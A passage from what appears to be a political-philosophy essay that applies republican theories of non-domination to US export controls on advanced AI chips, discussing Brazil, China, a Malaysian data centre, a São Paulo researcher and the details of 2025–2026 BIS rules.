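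Does a group need to be democratic for its members to count in this way? List and Pettit are inclined to see a dictatorship as an extension of the dictator. But Pettit has also written that most members of a group may be passive, so long as those in charge have to keep them pacified. Gädeke concludes that a basic power to protest is enough. Someone might object that people need more control over a state than over an orchestra before its decisions count as theirs, because they can't walk out of a state. Even if this is right, she argues, the subjects of a dictatorship have what she calls constitutive power, the power to take over the institutions of the state and make them their own.

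Gädeke imagines a small country whose far stronger neighbour dominates it. Young guerrillas overthrow the small country's dictator and set out to build a free state. They can carry out their plans only while the neighbour approves or doesn't care. The neighbour therefore dominated the people even under the dictator, because it already had power over any state they might build. She gives the real example of lenders such as the International Monetary Fund, which can demand economic and political reforms from a government that urgently needs a loan.

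The argument is weaker for chips than for loans. A lender that can demand new institutions can shape the kind of state a people builds, while a government that withholds chips usually decides only whether that state gets chips. Much depends on how far public services rely on advanced AI and on what the licence conditions require. Chips can also help a regime watch its opponents, in which case refusing them might leave the people with more constitutive power. Still, BIS could refuse the guerrillas as easily as it refused the dictator, so it would keep its power over the country even after the government that gave it a reason to refuse was gone.

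Gädeke concludes that every state should be a full member of the international order, though the underlying claim belongs to its people. Others could still interfere with a member state, but only under shared institutions to which it belonged. She also wants individuals to be able to challenge international bodies, which might otherwise hear only from governments.

Pettit comes close to this in practice. He notes that even authoritarian states claim to speak for their people, so others can hold them to the ideal in argument, and he has suggested that treating them as legitimate might improve how they behave at home. But on his view, other states could stop doing so if it no longer helped, whereas Gädeke thinks authoritarian states are entitled to this treatment.

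Someone would also have to decide which states meet Pettit's condition of being representative. If the United States decided, it would gain another unchecked power, because it could end a country's right to complain by reclassifying it. A neutral body might do the job better, but every importing government would have reason to fear it. Gädeke's rule is safer for a system of appeals because nobody has to judge whether a government is representative before hearing its complaint.

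### Domination without a dominator

Another objection to Pettit is that he recognises domination only where an identifiable agent imposes it, deliberately or through neglect. He may therefore overlook global structures that leave some peoples at the mercy of others even though nobody planned it.

A few companies came to control parts of the chip supply chain largely by being better than their competitors, not because anyone designed it as a system of government. A university in Nairobi might be unable to rent the computing time it needs because larger customers have outbid it, and it would have no appeal because nobody refused its request.

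Pettit replies that only agents can dominate, but that structures can make it easier for them to do so. He calls living under such structures "structural domination" and thinks that reducing domination by agents will often mean changing the structures first. A high price for computing time would not itself be domination in his sense, but the concentrated market behind it still matters because it lets a government, a chip designer or a cloud company shut out a customer who has nowhere else to go.

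This reply works well for BIS, which is plainly an agent. It also shows that a remedy against BIS alone might achieve little. If a court took away the agency's discretion, the Dutch government would still have legal power over exports of EUV machines, and Nvidia could still choose whom to supply first. An importing party might need rights against each of them, or a second source of chips that made their refusals less serious.

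Other republicans give structures a larger role. In *Republicanism and Global Justice*, Laborde argues that republicans should try to reduce the global inequalities that support "capability-denying domination", which keeps people from having basic capabilities. She offers this as a preliminary sketch. In *What is a Free State?*, Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue that globalisation has created unchecked powers through which companies as well as governments can dominate states, and that this exposes those states' citizens to domination too.

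Laborde and Ronzoni argue that a state needs more than formal independence to be free. Ronzoni describes countries that hold regular elections while outside pressure takes their most important decisions out of democratic control. A government may keep labour standards low for fear that a company will move its factories abroad, even if the company never threatens to.

Ronzoni wants separate peoples to govern together where they can damage each other's democracy, rather than have states withdraw from one another. Governing together suits chips better than self-sufficiency would, since even the United States depends on the other supplier states.

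### Brazil and China

Suppose Brazil's government wants advanced chips for a public computing centre and needs an American licence to get them. The Brazilian people have a claim to non-domination against the United States, which their government makes for them. If other supplier states coordinate their refusals with Washington, the Brazilian people have a claim against those states too. Laborde and Ronzoni would say they also have a claim against any company with similar power over the country.

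Pettit proposes a "straight-talk test" for relations between peoples. Their representatives should be able to deal with each other without anyone having to sound like a supplicant or being entitled to sound like a master. If Brazilian diplomats stay quiet in an unrelated trade dispute because a chip licence is pending, the relationship fails the test.

Gädeke and Pettit would agree about Brazil as it is now, but they would disagree if a military junta took over. On Pettit's view, the state would then lose its claim, while the Brazilian people would keep theirs but have no government to press it. On Gädeke's view, the state would keep its standing, because Washington's power would still limit whatever Brazilians built after the junta.

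China is the harder case. Its citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out of office, so the state fails Pettit's condition unless someone can show that it represents them in the weaker sense and does not oppress them. If nobody can show this, the United States does not owe the Chinese government a forum for complaints, but it must still consider Chinese individuals.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes American chip controls as a way to keep AI capabilities from adversaries, above all China. The controls' defenders say the aim is to deny these countries whole AI "ecosystems", meaning the benefits an economy gets from using compute widely. If the controls succeeded, they would affect ordinary people there, such as patients and shopkeepers, as well as the army. On Pettit's view these people have a claim, but they have no obvious way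 to make it, because their government does not represent them and BIS does not answer to them.

Gädeke would let the Chinese state raise the complaint. She points out that a regime that dominates its citizens politically may still act for them economically, for instance by enforcing contracts or keeping the currency stable. Securing chips for hospitals could be another example. China would not necessarily get the chips, since a shared forum could uphold a refusal. But its government could ask for surveillance hardware by invoking a right that belongs to its people, which is a strong reason to let Chinese citizens make their own complaints.

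China is also harder to dominate than Brazil, because it can make some chips itself and work around some of the controls. A Chinese complaint might therefore be valid but concern milder domination than Brazil's does.

### A data centre and a researcher

The Malaysian-owned data centre has the weakest claim in its own right, because Pettit sees no harm in dominating a corporate body as such. It can complain only on behalf of people. Its owners have property and contracts at stake, its staff have their occupations, and its customers may need the computing time for work that matters more than either of these interests.

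Gädeke's account of groups gives the company a somewhat stronger claim to protection, because its members also make plans together, as the members of an orchestra do. An unchecked licensing power dominates them in that shared activity. But her strongest reasons for protecting states do not apply to firms. Employees can resign more easily than citizens can emigrate, and people do not rely on a data centre to protect their other freedoms. A firm can also dominate its customers if they have no other supplier and it can cut them off at will.

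It still makes sense to let the company object, since it applied for the chips and knows why it wanted them. Its right to object would work like a trustee's right to sue, which exists for the sake of the beneficiaries. If an American company such as Microsoft owned the same building, many of its managers and shareholders could vote and lobby in the United States, but the Malaysian customers would have no more influence there than before.

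A university researcher's claim to freedom needs no such argument, because she is a person. Suppose she is a biologist in São Paulo who rents computing time from an American cloud company. She has a claim against the company if it can close her account at will, against the United States if it can make the company do so, and against her own university or government if either can cut her off without a hearing. Hamilton argues that protecting republican freedom requires giving dominated individuals ways to hold the more powerful party to account. A right that only Brazil's foreign ministry could use would not give her a way to do that.

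The biologist's position also shows why personal and collective claims need separate treatment. The United States might guarantee every Brazilian researcher 10,000 hours of computing time a year while keeping a veto over Brazil's national computing centre. The biologist could then plan her experiments with confidence, but Brazilians could not collectively plan a public AI service. Or Brazil might gain full control over its chip imports and then let a minister hand out computing time to his friends. Pettit and Gädeke would both object to each arrangement. If the biologist worked in Shanghai, both would still recognise her personal claim, but only Gädeke would also give the Chinese state standing to complain on its people's behalf.

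### Can a government bargain her claim away?

Suppose Brazil gets chips for a computing centre by agreeing that no Brazilian may train a model above a certain size without American approval, and that nobody may appeal a refusal. The government signs because the centre will benefit millions of people, while the approval rule affects only a few hundred researchers.

Pettit distinguishes limits that a state accepts, for example in a treaty, from limits that others impose on it. An alcoholic can hand over the key to his drinks cupboard, but his brother cannot hand it over for him. A representative government falls between the alcoholic and the brother, because the researchers share control of it but may have opposed this deal. Pettit's "tough-luck test" helps to judge such a case. It requires that people who lose a political decision be able to regard it as bad luck under terms they share with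 everyone else, not as the work of a hostile or indifferent will.

A general limit on model size could pass this test if Brazilians debated it openly and it applied equally to everyone. The ban on appeals could not pass, because each refusal would come from a foreign official whom no researcher could challenge, and researchers would have good reason to wonder whether he disliked their work or their politics. Brazil's signature also counts for less if the country had no other source of chips, because the agreement may then result from the domination it is supposed to remedy.

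None of these republicans gives a government the right to bargain over everything. Ronzoni says each person holds the claim to non-domination against everybody else, which must include her own government. Gädeke says the collective claim belongs to the people, so the state can press it only on their behalf. Pettit denies that a people's sovereign liberties include oppressing its own members. Brazil may therefore bargain over the number of chips, the limit on model size or the duty to report large training runs, but it cannot give up a researcher's right to contest a decision about her.

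An agreement with China raises a further problem for Pettit. If the Chinese government accepted limits, Chinese researchers could not regard them as their own, even if the limits were sensible and applied equally in every country. Gädeke can treat such an agreement as one between members of a common order, provided that the researchers can also challenge how officials apply it.

The table gives each complainant's standing. The entries for the firm and the researcher apply the theories to cases that the theorists do not discuss.

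| Complainant | Pettit | Gädeke | Laborde and Ronzoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The state can complain for its people | The same, and it would keep this standing under a dictatorship | The state can complain, about companies as well as governments |
| China | The state has no claim; its people and individual citizens do | The state has standing, but the claim belongs to its people | The state can complain, with possible exceptions for oppressive regimes |
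| Data-centre operator | No claim as a firm; owners, staff and customers have claims | Its members also have a claim as a group | The people affected have claims; the firm may itself dominate others |
| University researcher | A personal claim, plus a share in her people's claim | The same, with a state to press the collective claim under any regime | A personal claim against everyone, including her own government |

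## Stating and testing the case against benevolent oversight

A Brazilian minister and a biologist in São Paulo could use the same argument against a supplier state that oversees AI with the best of intentions:

1. Supplier states can remove or replace the options that importing parties have in developing and using AI.
2. Importing parties cannot check this power.
3. The supplier states' good will leaves the power in place.
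4. Anyone with an unchecked power over such choices dominates the people who make them.
5. Rule by domination is illegitimate.

It follows that AI oversight by supplier states is illegitimate, even if it is benevolent and its decisions are wise. "Illegitimate" here means that the overseer has no right to impose its decisions on the people they affect.

### Sources for the premises

Premises 3, 4 and 5 come from Pettit. In his 2010 work on international order, he rejected what he called the "benevolent-despot solution", in which a great power protects weaker peoples from each other and treats them all well. He objected that they would still live at its mercy.

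Pettit was writing about relations between peoples in general and does not discuss chips. Premises 1 and 2 apply his theory to chips, so they depend on facts about the chip trade.

Other writers have made parts of the argument. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) concludes that, by Pettit's standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent AI system that governed people would dominate them if they could not effectively contest its decisions. Hamilton applies republican theory to AI and the companies that make it. Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* comes closest to the argument about compute itself. Vipra objects that one government could determine what the whole world may do in advanced AI training, and that people who welcome the concentrated chip market do not discuss what this would mean. But Vipra argues from surveillance, competition and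 distrust between countries, not from the republican idea of freedom.

Governments had the power described in premise 1 long before modern AI. During the Cold War, officials in Washington decided whether India could buy an American supercomputer and how powerful it could be. The Pentagon opposed India's request, citing its nuclear weapons programme and its ties to the Soviet Union. According to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray.

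The AI Diffusion Rule gives some evidence for premise 2. Turkel reports in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO allies of the United States, complained that the rule "risks creating artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". They could ask Washington to reconsider but could not force it to. The next administration abandoned the rule, but could just as easily have kept it.

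### From domination to illegitimacy

Premise 5 is the weakest. Pettit calls the domination of a representative state a "pro tanto evil", meaning that it is bad but might be outweighed. He thinks domination can have "compensating effects" when a state serves only a few of its members, because outsiders who control that state may protect everyone else in it. According to Gädeke, Pettit's reasoning also covers states that dominate people abroad. Laborde and Ronzoni similarly think that, to reduce domination overall, outsiders might have to infringe a state's basic independence in exceptional cases, such as a failed state or an oppressive regime.

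Whether a government has a right to a power is a separate question from whether it should give that power up today. Someone could therefore agree that the United States dominates Brazil through its control of chips and still think it should keep doing so because the alternative is worse.

Suppose a bus driver faints and a passenger grabs the wheel. Nobody chose her, and nobody can safely stop her. She should pull over. But she doesn't gain the right to drive the route next week, and if she passes several good places to stop, the emergency no longer excuses her.

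Gädeke denies that benefits can compensate for domination. One practical reason she gives is that domination can be political, economic or cultural, and reducing one kind may increase another. Critics of democracy promotion, for instance, argue that outsiders who impose elections on a country often strengthen the elites who already dominate it.

Her other reasons are more fundamental. Somebody has to judge whether the expected benefits are large enough, and if the powerful state judges this alone, it is already using the unchecked power it is trying to justify. Domination is also a continuing relationship, whereas a benefit usually comes from a particular act. A government might refuse one shipment to prevent a disaster, but the buyer depends on that government all year, including in decisions unrelated to disasters.

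For Gädeke, a government could justify a refusal only under shared institutions that check its power, and those institutions would end the domination that needed justifying.

Gädeke's point about who decides is hard to answer, since a supplier state would be judging its own case. But so does the bus passenger who takes the wheel, and it would be strange to tell her to let go. If no shared institution exists and building one would take years, a government that could stop a disaster has a strong reason to do so. Pettit and Gädeke can agree that this government has no right to rule the people it protects, but they disagree about whether its dominating position could ever be worth keeping for a while.

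A defender of oversight might instead reject Pettit's idea of legitimacy in favor of fiduciary theory, which Criddle and Fox-Decent apply to international law. This theory treats a government as something like a trustee, who manages property for someone else and need not be chosen by that person. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* explains that the theory requires the trustee to act in people's interest and the arrangement to remain revocable. Benevolent oversight could meet the first condition. But Brazilians cannot dismiss the US government as the trustee of their chip supply, so unchecked oversight would fail the second condition and be illegitimate even under a theory that permits much more guardianship than Pettit's.

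### A seller's right to refuse

An objection to premise 1 is that a country that keeps its chips has not interfered with anyone, just as a shopkeeper who won't sell you a bicycle hasn't taken one away from you. On this view, a country that sells chips with conditions has only made an offer. If the objection is right, premise 1 is false and the argument fails.

Pettit accepts part of this. In his 2010 account, an offer that the other party can refuse is not alien control, because it adds an option and leaves the old ones unchanged. If the United States offers Malaysia chips in return for inspections, Malaysia can accept or go on without them, as before.

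This works only if the buyer can refuse without serious harm. Pettit distinguishes making an offer from exploiting someone's dependency, and his example in *Republicanism* is a pharmacist who demands an extortionate price for a medicine that a patient urgently needs. Patients expect to pay the usual price, so the pharmacist has made their options worse. A hospital network that already reads its scans with American chips is in a similar position, because it planned its service assuming it could buy replacements. A start-up that has never owned a chip is more like the customer in the bicycle shop.

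A more serious problem with the comparison is that the government is usually not the seller. Nvidia and the data centre in Malaysia would both like to make the sale, but BIS can block it. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also stop a Taiwanese factory from delivering a chip designed elsewhere in Asia. The government is therefore more like a neighbour who can forbid every shop in town to serve you than a shopkeeper who refuses to serve you.

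The neighbour might point out that the shops use tools she sold them. That gives her some claim, particularly if the shops accepted her terms when they bought the tools. But someone who sells a carpenter a saw doesn't normally choose the carpenter's customers, and the shops' customers never agreed to the neighbour's terms.

Chips that a buyer already owns are the hardest case for this objection. Some analysts have proposed hardware controls, which are features built into a chip that would let a third party monitor its use or shut it down remotely. Vipra writes that supporters of these controls imagine temporary licences, under which the owner would need continuing permission to use hardware already paid for. A government that shut down a chip this way would clearly remove an option the owner had.

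The seller could reply that the buyer knew about the switch and bought the chip anyway, but the buyer had little choice if nobody sold comparable chips without one. The switch may also be used for more than the buyer agreed to. Vipra gives the example of facial recognition, which police can introduce to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. Similarly, a government could later use a switch meant for stopping dangerous training runs to shut down a foreign rival of a company it favours.

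The objection does show that premise 1 is too broad. If South Korea made memory chips and kept them for its own hospitals, and buyers abroad could easily get similar ones elsewhere, it would not be dominating anyone. A state dominates others when it can stop other people's sales, control chips that other people own, or use a buyer's dependence to get what it wants.

### Preventing a catastrophe

Defenders of oversight can accept all this and say that some dangers matter more. If unchecked control over chips were the only way to stop someone from building an AI system that killed millions of people, a right of appeal would not make up for failing to prevent those deaths. Pettit's list of sovereign liberties also suggests that a people probably has no protected claim to endanger other peoples.

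In June 2026 the US government used unchecked power for the sake of safety, applying export controls to AI models rather than chips. The American developer Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against dangerous uses, and had given selected users Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic then disabled the models for all its customers.

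The government was concerned about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Anthropic disagreed about the danger. According to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, that the demonstration revealed a few minor, known weaknesses, and that other public models could find similar ones without any bypass.

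The Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by 1 July. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the department never explained them and that they began after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a more favourable account, in which the government allowed the release once Anthropic had promised extra safeguards.

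The officials may have been right. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the flaw minor, and if the danger was real, nobody would want officials acting on a Friday evening to wait for a hearing. But the urgency only justifies postponing a review until after they had acted. Nineteen days later, outsiders still couldn't tell whether the government had acted because it was worried about hackers or because it was quarrelling with the company. If the details were too sensitive to publish, officials could have shown them to a reviewer in confidence.

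Foreign users were in a worse position than Anthropic, which could at least talk to the officials. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, point out that the European Union could not keep the models available in Europe despite its extensive AI laws.

Some AI dangers would not justify control over chips. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. Astral Codex Ten quotes reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. The company's leaders decided not to. A chip licence would not have helped, but a rule about when companies must call the police might have.

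Neither incident was a catastrophe, so the case for oversight depends largely on forecasts. It would be foolish to ignore a danger only because it hasn't happened yet. But the forecasts have to show that unchecked oversight would make people safer than oversight with checks, not just that oversight would make them safer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI disaster is 1% a year without oversight, 0.2% with unchecked oversight, and 0.25% with oversight that lets buyers appeal against refusals. Unchecked oversight reduces the risk by 0.8 percentage points, but oversight with appeals would reduce it by 0.75, so only the remaining 0.05 points can count in favour of leaving appeals out. If appeals slowed the system so much that the risk stayed at 0.9%, leaving them out would account for 0.7 points of the reduction, and the catastrophe objection would be much stronger.

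Whether an official needs to act alone probably depends on the decision. Stopping a training run tonight may require it, but deciding whether a university can buy 500 chips next spring does not.

Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. Its supporters expect governments to consider it only in 2028 or 2029, when they think the danger will be too obvious to ignore. If they are right, governments have about two years to design checks. A government that spent those years building the controls without the checks could not reasonably cite the emergency as its excuse.

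### Protection from AI companies and armed states

Some defenders of oversight also worry about domination. Hamilton argues that AI companies are hard to hold to account because they operate in many countries and develop products faster than governments can regulate them. A government with far better AI than its neighbours could threaten them too. Pettit wants peoples to be free from domination by multinational corporations as well as by other states, so a republican can't simply tell supplier states not to oversee AI compute.

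Plan A is the most detailed attempt to address this worry through chips. Astral Codex Ten argues that the current AI race could end with one company collecting the income that now goes to the world's workers, then sharing its power with the most ambitious parts of its government. Under Plan A, the United States and China would instead set a gradually rising limit on AI capabilities. Developers would have to publish the research behind their models, and middle powers would get a share of the world's compute as a condition of joining. Plan A predicts that by 2035, under this arrangement, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading developer's compute.

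If the prediction is right, a researcher in Brazil could choose from several developers instead of one, which would be a real gain in freedom. But the proposal would also create a new power, because chips in data centres would eventually contain software that let either the United States or China halt them at any time.

Each government could use this to check the other, but a Brazilian data centre would depend on two governments instead of one. If either could halt it alone, and each had an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a halt would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or about 4%. If the software required both governments to agree, the chance would fall to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Requiring agreement would be much safer for Brazil, but Brazil would still have no part in the decision.

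Supporters of Plan A might say that governments regulate every dangerous product this way. Astral Codex Ten compares the plan's rules with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers also have to register and accept inspections. The comparison is a good answer to people who expect chip rules to bring mass surveillance, but not to a foreigner's complaint about domination. An American drug company can sue its regulator, and its owners and customers can vote in American elections, whereas the Brazilian data centre's customers can't vote in either of the countries that could switch it off.

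Another difficulty is that much of this power is already inside the supplier states. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute. If the US government wanted to protect Brazilians from those companies, it could regulate them under its own law, without a veto over the chips that Brazil buys for its hospitals. Using the veto might leave Brazil more dependent on the same companies. Plan A avoids this mistake because it also binds American and Chinese developers.

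Importing parties would have to trust the United States to follow the hardware controls itself. Vipra notes that if the United States could impose these controls on its own, other countries could not verify that it wasn't also making chips without them, or keeping a secret way around the monitoring. Astral Codex Ten admits that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on training new models that anyone can download, and leave out the duty to publish research.

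The danger from companies and armed states therefore justifies some oversight, perhaps a good deal of it, but not exempting the overseers from checks. A people freed from domination by a company is still dominated if its protector holds unchecked power over it, and Pettit rejected the benevolent despot for the same reason.

### Making or buying other chips

Premise 2 would be false if an importing party could easily get chips elsewhere. The party would not need a court or a treaty to protect it from BIS, because the possibility that it would switch suppliers would discourage officials from making unreasonable demands.

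China is the obvious alternative supplier. García-Herrero and Dutta put Huawei's AI chips about one generation behind the leading American designs. That gap may not matter to a hospital running a small model, but it matters a lot to a developer competing at the frontier. Customers would also have to change software. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and Huawei's main equivalent is much less widely used.

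Even buyers who were happy with Huawei's chips might struggle to get enough of them, since Huawei ships far less computing power than Nvidia. According to an older estimate cited by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), American controls had held the Chinese foundry SMIC to the "low tens of thousands" of advanced wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned. SMIC may well have passed that figure since, but China would want many of the chips for itself.

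Building chips domestically is harder still. García-Herrero and Dutta think that only the United States and China can come close to controlling the whole production process. They recommend that other countries pool their computing capacity to keep essential services running if a supplier cuts them off. They compare this pool to a spare wheel because it is meant only as a temporary backup.

Europe's and India's experience gives some idea of the cost and time. The European Union already shares supercomputers in Finland, Italy and Germany. It has set up a €20 billion fund for much larger AI centres, but in early 2026 it was still inviting organisations to express interest in building them. India had 34,000 shared AI processors and wanted 100,000 by the end of 2026. García-Herrero and Dutta expect the members of these pooling projects to keep buying advanced chips from abroad. A pool would offer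 little protection if a foreign government could disable the chips inside it.

A country that buys its chips from China also depends on China. In 2025 the Chinese government extended its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in many electronic products, to some foreign-made goods containing even trace amounts of Chinese material. A country that replaced Nvidia chips with Huawei's to escape the US foreign direct product rule might face a similar Chinese rule.

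Two possible suppliers are still better than one, provided that they don't coordinate. Turkel argues that American restrictions encourage other countries to invest in alternatives, and Vipra makes the same argument about China. If they are right, supplier states will lose some of their power by imposing restrictions.

American officials' power over a buyer depends on how easily that buyer can switch suppliers. If a computing centre could switch by spending 10% more, officials could impose conditions it disliked a little, but it would leave if they imposed worse ones. If switching would double the centre's costs and take five years, it would have to accept almost any conditions. Most importers that need large amounts of advanced computing seem closer to the second case in 2026, although the hospital with its small model may already be in the first.

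### The version that survives

The objections leave a narrower argument:

1. A supplier state can stop others from selling chips to an importing party, or can control chips that the party already owns, and the party has no affordable substitute.
2. The party cannot contest these decisions in a forum that can change them, and has no share in control over the rules.
3. The supplier state's good will leaves this power in place.
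4. The supplier state therefore dominates the people who depend on those chips.
5. Domination is a serious wrong, and a benefit can justify keeping an unchecked power only if oversight with checks could not provide that benefit, and only for as long as this remains true.

On this version, a supplier state's benevolent oversight may not continue unchecked merely because it does good. For each check it leaves out, the state has to show that the check would defeat the purpose of the oversight. The state can still limit chips and act at once in an emergency, if it accepts a review of the emergency action soon afterwards.

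Gädeke would reject the exception in premise 5 because she thinks no benefit can justify domination, even briefly. Pettit could accept it. The exception is worth keeping, since without it a government would have to let a preventable disaster happen while diplomats negotiated the rules of a tribunal. But most licensing decisions fall outside it. If BIS refused chips for Brazil's public computing centre, for example, it would probably struggle to explain how a hearing a month later could cause a catastrophe.

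## Listing what American officials may decide about chips abroad

Some chip rules leave officials almost nothing to decide, like the hypothetical limit of 1,000 chips a year for each Malaysian data centre. Others only require buyers to ask for permission, so the buyers depend on what officials want. American controls, which reach further than any other supplier state's, include both kinds. American officials can also rewrite the rules, and have done so several times since the start of 2025.

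### Twenty-two months of changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), the rule would have divided countries into three tiers. Top-tier countries would have needed no licence for advanced chips. Middle-tier countries would have needed one, with a presumption of approval, while China and the rest of the bottom tier would have faced a presumption of refusal.

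In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies and allied governments had protested against it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. BIS promised a replacement without deciding what it would contain.

The unenforced rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left exporters unsure about an older requirement. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, and according to Holland & Knight (2026), exporters asked BIS whether it still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told them on 31 May 2026, a year after its announcement, to keep applying for licences. It added that, "until further notice from BIS",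 its guidance did not oblige genuine data-centre operators to stop using the chips they had.

Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had become more lenient towards China. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption of denial for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. BIS would now consider each application on its merits, provided that the chips were already on sale in the United States and the exporter met further conditions.

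US officials also changed how they treat other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) removed Cambodia from a list of arms-embargoed countries in February, after a decision by the US Secretary of State. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) eased controls on that country in July. In November, BIS required a licence for advanced chips going to the Emirates unless it had already approved everyone involved in the sale, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

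Suppose a Malaysian company began planning a data centre in January 2025. Malaysia was in the middle tier, so the company could expect to need licences and get them. After May it could expect to need none, as long as it had no Chinese parent, and it might have borrowed money and started building on that assumption. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule, effective three days later, that requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia, with no presumption of approval. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive, but this did not cover orders still at the factory.

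Press reports did not reliably predict the final rule. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), the news site The Information had listed Norway and South Africa among the countries that would need licences, but neither was in Bloomberg's account of the final rule. A company in Oslo might have spent money preparing for a requirement that was not imposed.

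Morrison Foerster thinks the long-term direction has been clear, because BIS has expanded its controls on advanced computing, though unevenly, since October 2022. A careful company could have predicted that the United States would keep trying to limit China's access to computing power, but a Malaysian company could not have worked out from this whether it would need a licence or how BIS would treat its application. After the November rule, BIS promised a Malaysian hospital's supplier case-by-case review, as it had promised a Chinese buyer of H200s in January.

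### What the November 2026 rule requires

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to stop this.

Under the main restriction, anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country needs an American licence if they know that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. "Chinese" here means any company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Even specialists can lose track of this list. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still named Cambodia in late November, when it was no longer on the list.

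A data centre can exceed the limit even if no Chinese company logs in. If a German software firm rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, BIS counts this as computing power provided "for" the carmaker, as Holland & Knight explain. BIS also adds together the capacity of data centres that share their work over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a large system among several buildings.

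Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether Chinese people or companies own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before going ahead. Otherwise, Holland & Knight say, BIS will presume the supplier knew about a prohibited use.

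The presumption can also apply to a data centre that has done nothing wrong. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, as saying that confidentiality agreements bind most operators there. Some operators provide only the building and electricity, and may not know who ultimately uses the computers inside.

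Another part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. The National Law Review (2026) lists what BIS will consider:

- the effect of the sale on American national security and foreign policy;
- how effective the importing country's own export controls are;
- how well that country coordinates with BIS on enforcement.

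Only the effect on the United States depends on the particular sale. A Malaysian company could have excellent locks, honest managers and no foreign customers, and still suffer because BIS thought the Malaysian government was doing too little. The company would have good reason to want its government to please BIS, even if the company thought BIS's demands were unreasonable.

This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, product, TPP, quantity and date of each sale.

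The rule also makes it harder for a country to get around these licences by designing its own chips. A designer in one of the five countries would normally need a foundry such as TSMC to make an advanced AI chip. According to The National Law Review, the foundry generally has to treat such a chip as a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Otherwise, the foundry needs an American licence to deliver the chip anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight say that Israeli designers face immediate disruption because Israel is outside the groups whose companies can be authorised, so they need individual approval from BIS.

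BIS can extend these restrictions without writing a new rule. In an is-informed notice, it tells a company that specified items need a licence because it sees an unacceptable risk that they will be used in a restricted data centre or diverted to one. It can send the notice to particular companies or publish it as an amendment to the regulations. If BIS notified only the supplier, a buyer might not learn of the notice until its chips failed to arrive.

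The Secretary of Commerce can also add countries to the five. He must consult either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes, but consulting them does not require getting their agreement. BIS also says it will look for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences, lower their status under American export law, or put foreign companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List.

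### Chips that are already abroad

The rule can apply to chips that left the factory years ago. If a data centre starts giving Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of access, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in importing them.

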